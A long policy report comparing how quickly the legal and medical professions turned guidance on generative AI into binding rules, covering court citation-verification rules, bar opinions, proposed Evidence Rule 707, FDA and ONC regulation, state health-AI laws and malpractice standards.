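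Law was quick to adopt binding rules on generative AI, but the rules vary from judge to judge. A lawyer with cases before three federal judges might have to disclose AI use to one, certify human review to another and do nothing special for the third.

### Advice from the bars

Bar associations started a little later than judges, and their guidance addressed far more people. The State Bar of California published practical guidance in November 2023. The Florida Bar issued Ethics Opinion 24-1 in January 2024, and a New York State Bar Association task force published its report that April.

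The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release. It applied the existing model rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spent.

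The opinion is soft guidance, but a state disciplinary board may find it persuasive when interpreting the board's own rules. This gives the opinion indirect force, similar to the force negligence law gave anaesthesia standards.

### Was Colorado first?

On 8 January 2026, Colorado's highest court amended the state's professional conduct rules to address AI. An article in Colorado Lawyer calls these the first AI-specific amendments to lawyers' ethics rules in the country. It was written by the chair of the subcommittee that drafted the changes, a justice of the court, and the judge who chairs the parent committee.

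Florida's Supreme Court unanimously adopted amendments on generative AI on 29 August 2024. They took effect on 28 October, more than fourteen months before Colorado's. *Florida Takes a Measured Approach to Ethical Guardrails on Generative AI*, by Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, describes the changes, which mention generative AI by name. One tells lawyers to understand its benefits and risks, another warns that it may endanger confidentiality, and two more tell lawyers to consider safeguards when their firms or assistants use it. The Florida Bar had published the proposals for comment and received none.

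Artigliere points out that Florida changed only comments, but this does not support Colorado's claim, because Colorado did not change the text of any rule either. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) marks the competence rule itself "no change". The court revised one comment on keeping up with technology to bring it into line with the ABA's 2012 wording, and added another listing about ten rules that AI use can implicate. It also added a paragraph to the introductory note on the rules' scope, warning that lawyers who use technology may face discipline "for a resulting violation of these Rules".

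The violation must still be of some other rule, although that last phrase sounds like a penalty. Colorado's drafters wanted this because they started from the principle that the rules apply whatever technology a lawyer uses, and they hoped to avoid repeated amendments as AI changed. The state had also shown that it could discipline lawyers without new wording. In November 2023 its disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill, who had cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT in a court filing.

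On the definitions used here, Colorado and Florida both updated soft guidance, and neither amendment ends the lag.

### The state rules of June 2026

New York's court system took the other approach and wrote a rule for filings, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, three years and six months after ChatGPT's release. According to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), lawyers may use AI and need not disclose it, but must review each paper carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A single falsehood can lead to sanctions, an order to pay the other side's fees, or discipline. Part 161 builds on older bans on frivolous arguments and false statements to a court. It sets a common minimum, and individual judges may still add their own AI rules.

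On 28 May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the rule on signing court documents, mainly to replace the varied disclosure and certification orders of local circuits with a uniform requirement. Anyone who signs a document now represents that the authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. The court had not published the text beforehand, so it opened a 75-day comment period on the day of adoption. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) explains that the amendment took effect on 15 June, 18 days after adoption. The federal rules on electronic discovery took more than two years to go from publication to effect.

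Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*, reports that the amended rule sets explicit sanctions for false citations. Florida took about two years and five months, counted from Ethics Opinion 24-1, to turn advice on checking AI output into a requirement.

Connecticut's state judges issued a requirement in the same month. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. The judges threatened sanctions that could end a case, which is harsher than the fine in *Mata*. The New York and Florida rules mention evidence less directly or not at all.

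Rhode Island took the same approach as Colorado. On 17 June 2026 its Supreme Court amended a comment on competence to say that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of "existing and developing technology". The same order, *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026), adopted interim guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and judges. These are often stricter in tone than the binding rules elsewhere. A lawyer "must" check every citation before filing, must tell clients about AI use if they ask, and may not bill two hours for work that AI reduced to one. Yet the court states that the guidelines do not amend the conduct rules or carry the force of law. New York imposes much the same duty to check citations, but the two states differ in who can be punished for ignoring it.

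| State and date in force | What it asks for | Penalty | Where the change was made | Lag from 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 28 October 2024 | Understand generative AI's risks; consider safeguards | None of its own | Comments | Not binding |
| Colorado, 8 January 2026 | Keep up with technology; keep exercising independent judgment | None of its own | Comments and a scope paragraph | Not binding |
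| New York, 1 June 2026 | Check AI-assisted filings for fabricated material | Sanctions, fees, discipline | Rule text | 3 years 6 months |
| Florida, 15 June 2026 | Represent that cited authorities exist and that citations are accurate | Sanctions | Rule text | 3 years 6½ months |
| Rhode Island, 17 June 2026 | Keep up with existing and developing technology | None of its own | Comment, with advisory guidelines | Not binding |
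| Connecticut, issued June 2026 | Verify AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence | Sanctions, up to ending the case | Requirement for court filers | About 3½ years to issue |

All three binding entries regulate court filings, while all three comment entries amend the general code of professional conduct. Courts can reject a document when it is filed, and they see fake citations themselves. A conduct code also has to cover contracts and letters of advice that no judge will read, and the states have so far preferred to deal with AI there by explaining existing duties.

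Black, a New York lawyer who writes on legal technology, also thinks the filing rules are redundant. She finds it close to absurd that a supreme court had to tell lawyers to cite cases that exist. She sees the problem as incompetence, which courts could already punish. *Mata* shows she is right about that power, but a rule that signers read each time they file may stop a careless lawyer before the harm is done, whereas a fine comes afterward. Florida's version also relieved lawyers of several inconsistent local requirements.

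Guidance has continued to appear since the rules were made. The New York State Bar Association's delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October, five months after Part 161 took effect. The 96-page document covers fees, recording of conversations and AI agents, which a rule on court papers does not settle. Elsewhere the work has barely begun. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on 24 November to study AI in the courts and recommend safeguards.

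### California's three drafts

California has the best documented attempt to turn AI guidance into binding rules. The state's November 2023 guidance was not binding, and the State Bar called it a living document. On 22 August 2025 the clerk of the state's Supreme Court, writing on the court's behalf, directed the State Bar to consider adding the guidance's principles to the Rules of Professional Conduct. The clerk also directed it to consider agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human prompting.

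The State Bar's ethics committee approved a first draft on 13 March 2026 and opened it for comment until 4 May. The draft proposed changes to the comments on six existing rules instead of a separate AI rule. The six rules cover competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, honesty towards courts, and the supervision of lawyers and of other staff. The most demanding change, to the competence comment, would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output they used for a client, with no exception for routine work.

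The California Bar's proposed changes would appear alongside its rules, but all of them were to comments, so even the strictest draft would have remained soft guidance. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) nevertheless described the package as a move from guidance into enforceable rules and expected it to be stronger than other states' ethics opinions.

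The next version was milder. After the first round of comments the committee approved a revised draft on 12 June 2026 and invited comments until 6 August. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the differences:

- On competence, lawyers would have to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of their AI use, but the express duty to verify now applied to cited authorities and no longer to all output.
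- On communication, the first draft required lawyers to give clients enough information whenever AI significantly affected the cost, scope or risk of the work. The second asked lawyers to evaluate, throughout the case, what they owed the client.
- On confidentiality, the first draft treated entering client information into an AI tool as revealing it if there was a material risk of improper access, retention or use. The second required a substantial risk of improper use and listed factors for judging it.

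The committee left the comments on honesty towards courts and on supervision unchanged. They include a duty to make sure that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

Meanwhile the soft guidance moved faster. The State Bar of California's staff report *Agenda Item 6.3* proposed a 2026 edition of the practical guidance that covered agentic AI, and the State Bar's trustees approved the edition in May. The conduct rules then went out for comment yet again, with a deadline of 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar's *Public Comment* page. After that the committee can revise the text once more, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision.

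When the current comment period closes, more than three years and one month will have passed since the guidance, and nearly seventeen months since the court's letter. In California, the court that asked for the change also has the power to adopt it. Drafting and consultation have taken up the time, and consultation has so far made the comments less demanding.

### Rule 707 and the Tenth Circuit

In 2025 and 2026 the federal judiciary tried to make rules for AI at both the national and local levels. A national rule must pass through a chain of committees, the Supreme Court and Congress, while a local rule can be adopted by the court that will apply it.

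The national attempt, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would have applied the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. When a human expert identifies a face, Rule 702 requires the prosecutor to show that the expert's methods were reliable. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when the prosecutor instead offers a facial recognition match through an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works.

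A federal evidence rule goes through six stages:

1. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, drafts a text. It voted eight to one to seek comments on Rule 707, according to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, and stressed that this implied no presumption in favour of adopting it.
2. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees, decides whether to publish the draft. It agreed in June 2025.
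3. The public comments for about six months. The judiciary published Rule 707 in August 2025.
4. The advisory committee reads the comments and votes. It can recommend the rule, revise it, hold it for study or drop it, and a major revision may need a new round of comments.
5. The Standing Committee and then the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, must approve a recommended rule.
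6. The Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress by 1 May. Unless Congress intervenes, the rule takes effect on 1 December.

Rule 707 stopped at the fourth stage when the advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to recommend it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Furman (2026), explained the decision to the Standing Committee, which met on 3 and 4 June. A few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The ABA called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

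Commenters also disagreed about how to prove reliability. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought independent validation tests could be enough. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side.

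Had the committee approved the rule in May 2026, it could have taken effect on 1 December 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated after the vote that any version was more than three years away. The proposals that the judiciary published in August 2026 included changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026). If the committee published a new draft in August 2027 and met no further obstacle, the rule would take effect on 1 December 2029, which is consistent with Bloomberg Law's estimate and seven years after ChatGPT's release.

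The committee has since scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes are needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI project amid complaints about burdens on litigators and difficulty in defining AI.

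Even committee approval would not have guaranteed Rule 707's adoption. A companion proposal on defendants' past convictions, Rule 609, won the advisory committee's final approval by seven votes to two the same day Rule 707 stalled. The executive arm of the Judicial Conference then intervened and the Justice Department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*.

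The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, needed much less time. Under the federal appellate rules, a majority of an appeals court's active judges can adopt a local rule after public notice and comment, if it is consistent with national rules and does not merely duplicate them. The court revises its rules every year. In the previous cycle, the Tenth Circuit (2025) took comments in August and September, promised a final text by 1 December and put it into effect on 1 January.

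The AI rule followed the same schedule a few weeks later. The court published a draft in September 2026 and accepted comments until 18 October, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. The court received only a few comments. The judges adopted the rule on 20 November. It applies from 1 January 2027, about three and a half months after the draft and four years and one month after ChatGPT's release, and covers federal appeals from six states.

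The rule requires lawyers and people without lawyers to certify that a person has checked any filing prepared with AI. The checker must confirm that each authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (РАПСИ, 2026), a Russian legal news agency's summary of the court's documents and Reuters' reporting. The court can treat an issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal, impose a fine or make the offender pay the other side's costs (also reported in Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). It can punish the lawyer, the client or both, and it can start disciplinary proceedings.

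The Tenth Circuit already had some of these powers. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (December 2025), it rejected an employment appeal on its merits and added that it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal because of the appellant's misuse of generative AI. The rule adds the certificate and an explicit list of consequences. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that filers already had to check their documents but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked.

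The two routes differ in speed partly because Rule 707 addresses a harder problem. Everyone agrees that a cited case should exist, but people disagree about what proves an AI system reliable, and a national evidence rule would bind every federal trial court. The short procedure also does not always produce a rule. The Fifth Circuit drafted its own AI requirement in late 2023 and abandoned it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. РАПСИ reports that the Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt one. State and county courts in its area have also adopted AI rules. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification and provides for sanctions, and Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (2026) reports similar rules in two Oklahoma counties.

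### Ontario and New South Wales

Two jurisdictions outside the United States had broad binding rules on citations well before New York. Ontario amended its rules of civil procedure from 1 December 2024, two years and a day after ChatGPT's release. Written arguments must now include a signed statement that the lawyer is satisfied every listed authority is authentic. The rule does not mention AI, so it applies whether a junior lawyer or a chatbot invented a case. In May 2025, in *Ko v. Li*, a Toronto judge cited the rule in ordering a lawyer to explain why he should not hold her in contempt for citing cases that did not exist.

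In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales put a practice note into effect on 3 February 2025, a lag of two years and two months. It requires anyone who writes a submission to verify that its citations exist and are accurate. It also bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, because these should be in the witness's own words. None of the general American rules described above contains such a ban.

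Ontario, like the American federal courts, took up citations before AI evidence. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with a text expected in November 2026, almost two years after the citation rule. Having one committee for the whole province helps to explain why Ontario was quicker than the United States, which has fifty state systems and a separate federal one, but the evidence rules have still not come quickly.

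### Fewer invented citations

The data consultant Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known count of court decisions that deal with citations invented by AI. His worldwide database listed about 500 by early November 2025, and that year he said the pace had risen from a few cases a month to a few a day. In June 2026 Black still described an exponential surge. By November, however, Henderson reported Charlotin's finding that cases had decreased during 2026, which he attributed to greater awareness and better language models. Henderson gives no totals, so the size of the fall is unclear.

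The database counts decisions in which a court noticed fake citations, and a decision may come months after the filing. Judges who once wrote an opinion about each fake citation may also now deal with some of them more briefly. The count is therefore a rough guide to how many fake citations lawyers and litigants file.

If the fall is real, it supports Black's view that courts could have relied on existing duties. The New York, Florida and Connecticut rules came only in the middle of the year and the Tenth Circuit's had not yet taken effect, so these rules can explain little of a decline across 2026. Better models would have reduced the number of fake cases even if no court had acted. A rule that courts adopt while the problem is shrinking may add a line to every filing for little benefit.

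Lawyers became aware of invented citations largely because judges fined people and published the orders, and hundreds of judge-made requirements and bar opinions repeated the warning. We cannot tell from Charlotin's explanation how much of the effect came from those local rules and how much from publicity. The newer rules also add little work. New York and Florida require lawyers to check but not to disclose, so a lawyer who already reads the cases has nothing more to do.

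The decline does not affect the problems with AI evidence or client confidentiality. Better models may make both worse, since more convincing deepfakes are harder to detect and lawyers may be tempted to enter more client information into a more useful assistant.

Many of the people who filed the fake citations in Charlotin's database had no lawyer, so ABA opinions and comments to lawyers' conduct rules did not cover them. The rules in Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit apply to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers. Rashonna Moore, whose appeal the Tenth Circuit was ready to dismiss over her use of AI, represented herself, so amending the lawyers' code would not have covered her.

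## How long has medicine taken?

Medicine had binding rules on AI products before ChatGPT existed, because makers of all but the simplest medical devices have long needed the government's permission to sell them. Rules on how doctors use general chatbots came later, and state legislatures wrote most of them. The earliest, a Utah law on telling patients about AI, took effect seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, while the legal profession had its first judge's order after six months. State medical boards license doctors and can suspend them, but in four years none appears to have made an AI rule of its own.

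### Why the device came before the doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices under a 1976 statute. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers of riskier devices must show the agency evidence before selling them, so the FDA could judge AI products without a new law. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. According to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a talk by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards, IDx-DR was the first autonomous AI the agency authorised.

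The FDA still oversees a device after it goes on sale and can order a recall, but the states, not the FDA, regulate how doctors practise. Congress has told the agency not to interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient, even for a purpose the maker did not intend. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a general assistant and made no medical claims that would have made it a device. A doctor who typed a patient's symptoms into it was therefore practising medicine, and her only duty was the existing one to use reasonable skill and care.

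This division makes sense because a manufacturer sells one product for a stated purpose, which the FDA can test, while doctors treat patients one at a time and often have to depart from a label. But a general chatbot fits neither half, since its maker states no medical purpose and the doctor's board has no rule about it. Doctors have meanwhile adopted AI quickly. Sherman cites a June 2026 national survey in which 81 per cent of physicians used it, more than double the share in 2023.

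### Advice from the profession

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted its first AI policy in June 2018. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, its board approved broader principles covering generative AI, disclosure to patients, liability and insurers' use of algorithms. The AMA has since adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, explained in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* All of this is soft guidance, because the AMA is a voluntary association and does not license anyone.

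The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is closer to the power to discipline doctors, because its members are the boards that license them. In April 2024, seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, the boards' delegates adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The guidance leaves responsibility with the doctor even when a hospital or other employer supplied the AI (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*). The FSMB cannot discipline anyone itself, so its recommendations become binding only if a state board adopts them as rules.

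Few boards have come near that point. Sherman's talk includes a review of the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards from mid-2021 to August 2026. It found that 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023 and most had got no further than "awareness". West Virginia's board set up a committee, and North Dakota's bought an AI tool for its own investigations. Washington's medical commission was drafting a policy that only humans can be licensed. Oregon's board has published a statement of philosophy, *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence*, which is mostly optimistic about AI's effect on the standard of care.

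The next national document will also be advice. The Federation of State Medical Boards asked a new group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly on AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Under Sherman's timeline, the group would report to the delegates in April 2027, four years and five months after ChatGPT's release.

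New Mexico has gone furthest. Its medical board issued a short statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), on 8 November 2024, with an opening nearly the same as that of Oregon's statement. The board's revision of 21 August 2025, *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024), is much more like a rule. It requires doctors to tell patients when AI is used in their care, what it does, and how uncertain it is. Violations "may result in investigation and disciplinary action", from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence.

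Whether this policy is a binding rule is a close call. The board has power over every doctor it licenses, and the policy lists penalties. But the board issued it as a policy without adding it to the state's administrative code, and the penalties come from the existing Medical Practice Act, which punishes unprofessional or dishonorable conduct. To suspend a doctor who failed to mention an AI tool, the board would have to persuade a hearing officer or a court that the omission violated the Act. This report therefore treats the policy as guidance with indirect force, as it did Colorado's warning to lawyers, although New Mexico's text is firmer. If the policy counts as a rule, the lag is two years and nine months.

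The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. On 17 September 2025 the two issued seven elements of responsible AI use, which Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025) sets out for hospitals. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes the document as non-binding and lists governance, data security, reporting of safety events and checks for bias among its subjects.

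In June 2026 the Joint Commission began to certify hospitals for responsible AI use, but applying is voluntary, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. A hospital without the certificate keeps its accreditation and its Medicare payments. If the commission moved the certification's seven elements into its accreditation standards, they would bind most of the country's hospitals without a vote by any legislature.

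### The FDA's rules for software that changes

Device law was written for products that stay the same. A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again, which is awkward for software meant to be improved by retraining on new data. To address this, the FDA proposed letting makers get approval in advance for changes they could foresee, first in a discussion paper in April 2019 and then in an action plan in January 2021.

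Congress put this into law on 29 December 2022, three years and nine months after the discussion paper. A maker can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker needs a new application only for changes outside it. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, so the detailed advice on using the law came after the law itself. The statute passed 29 days after ChatGPT's release, but the timing is a coincidence, because the statute concerned medical devices and had been in preparation for years.

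The 2022 law is also a binding rule that gives the people it covers more freedom. The 1976 law already required a new application, and the 2022 law created a way to avoid one. Device makers wanted the change, which may help explain why a divided Congress passed it.

The FDA's guidance on software that advises doctors has loosened too. The 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 excludes such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. One, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they need not rely mainly on the software. A product that meets all four needs no FDA permission, so the agency's reading of the conditions matters even though its guidance is not binding.

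The FDA finalized that reading on 28 September 2022, nearly six years after the Act. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 text, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options would usually count as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate.

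The FDA made this change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size. The agency's commissioner said the change would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The first version had been in place for three years and three months.

### A transparency rule that lasted two years

The clearest case of softening in medicine comes from another part of the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). It certifies the software hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records, so the office can act as a gatekeeper.

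ONC proposed a transparency requirement for predictive tools in April 2023 and made it final that December. It applied from 1 January 2025, two years and one month after ChatGPT's release, and replaced an older requirement on decision support. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a company whose record software came with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to show its users 31 facts about the tool. These included who funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it worked and its known risks. The company also had to manage those risks.

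The office proposed to repeal the requirement on 29 December 2025, just under a year after it took effect. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, while the final rule removed only 14. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, adds that it revised seven more. The final rule still dropped the AI labels. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December 2026. The transparency requirement will therefore have been in force for a few days short of two years.

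Rule-makers took about twenty months from proposal to effect to create the requirement and twelve months to remove it. The office justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy and check software, not to doctors treating patients.

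Those commenters had the better argument about who reads the labels. The office's appeal to the FDA is weaker than it looks, because many of the decision tools inside patient records are not medical devices, and in January the FDA had widened the range of software it leaves alone. Each agency could point to the other while both asked for less. A hospital that wants the 31 facts can still require them in its purchase contract, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power or the staff to do so.

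### The rule against discrimination

The remaining federal rule covers the people who use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In August 2022 the health department proposed to apply it to clinical algorithms, partly because of formulas that treated patients differently by race. One formula could make a Black patient's kidneys seem healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood test result, which could delay a transplant referral.

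The department made the rule final in May 2024, and its requirements on these tools applied from 1 May 2025, two years and nine months after the proposal and two years and five months after ChatGPT's release. Hospitals, clinics and doctors who take federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits, and then reduce the risk of discrimination. The department can ultimately cut off funds.

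The rule is only partly about AI, since it covers paper flowcharts as well as neural networks. It does not prohibit tools that are equally wrong for everyone. But unlike the device law, it applies to clinics and doctors, and it was still in force in November 2026.

### State legislatures

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024. It required people in licensed occupations, including doctors, to disclose prominently to clients that they were dealing with generative AI, and it let the state fine those who did not. The rule took effect less than six months after the AMA's principles called for disclosure. A year later the legislature narrowed the duty to higher-risk exchanges, such as those in which a person shares health information and gets personal advice.

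California passed two laws on AI in health care in September 2024, and both took effect on 1 January 2025, two years and one month after ChatGPT's release. Under the first, AB 3030, a clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message and explain how to reach a person. No notice is needed if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. The state medical board can discipline doctors who break the law, but the legislature, not the board, created the duty.

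The second, SB 1120, covers insurers. An algorithm may not by itself deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary; a licensed clinician must make that decision. Records from a Medicare pilot, which uses private companies' AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, suggest how much clinician review can matter. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies are paid partly from the money that denials save.

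Doctors' organisations have found it easier to win binding rules on other people than on their own members. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120 and AB 489, the second of which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2026), AB 489 requires clear disclosure when an AI tool is in use and bans systems from posing as licensed professionals. Neither law sets rules for how a doctor uses AI in a diagnosis. In 2026 the California Nurses Association sponsored a bill that went further, AB 1979. It would require hospitals and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

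Texas law does cover how practitioners use AI in their own diagnoses. Since 1 September 2025, two years and nine months after ChatGPT's release, those who do so have had to review the records the AI creates and tell patients they use it. The state can seek civil penalties for violations.

Mental health has attracted the strictest laws. Nevada's took effect on 1 July 2025 and Illinois's that August. The Illinois law forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. By November 2026 seven states had such bans, and the other five were Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026,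 *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

These laws came about two and a half years or more after ChatGPT, but within months of the publicity about chatbots and people in distress. A ban is also easier to write than a standard for good use. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) covers a wider set, including laws on consent and bias.

### Utah's experiment

By June 2026 Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted "sandboxes" for health AI, in which the state suspends particular requirements, subject to conditions, while a company tests its product. Utah's AI office, which the 2024 Act created, used its sandbox to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI from January 2026. Doctors review the renewals in the first phase.

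The state's medical board did not control whether the pilot went ahead. On 20 April 2026 it wrote to the AI office, strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). The state declined. A medical board has authority over doctors, but whether that authority extends to a tool that acts without one depends on the wording of a statute written long before such tools existed.

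On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office and a state representative posted draft language for permanent rules, to be considered in the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft, which sorts clinical AI by what it may do before a clinician decides. An assistive system may suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a provider decides. A directive system may act before a provider looks at the case, as long as it keeps to an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The office calls the text "not set in stone". If it passes, Utah will have moved from a trial under a waiver to a binding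 rule about a year after the first AI renewals.

### Malpractice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses describe it, and courts in many states let them rely on professional guidelines. A guideline can therefore cost a doctor money even if no regulator enforces it, as happened with the 1986 anaesthesia standards.

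Hospitals face the same risk. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost part of his leg after a doctor set it in a badly fitted cast. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital and accepted that the jury could consider accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A lawyer could also offer the Joint Commission's seven elements as evidence, even if they are voluntary.

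The law may be giving guidelines more weight. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a new restatement of medical malpractice. It gives evidence-based guidelines a clearer role and defines the standard as reasonable care, whereas older law relied more on what doctors customarily did.

AI guidance is still poorly suited to this use. The anaesthesia standards specified what a doctor should monitor, so a jury could see whether she had done it. The AMA and FSMB documents mostly tell doctors to use judgment and remain accountable, which they already had to do. Of the documents described here, New Mexico's instruction to inform the patient comes closest to something a witness could check, but a patient would still have to show that not being told about the AI caused the injury.

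Malpractice law can also discourage doctors from relying on AI. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that a doctor is legally safest when she follows standard care, and so has a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. That advice becomes outdated quickly when four in five doctors use AI for something. Once a tool is ordinary practice, a doctor who ignores it may have to justify that choice, even though no rule-maker decided on the change.

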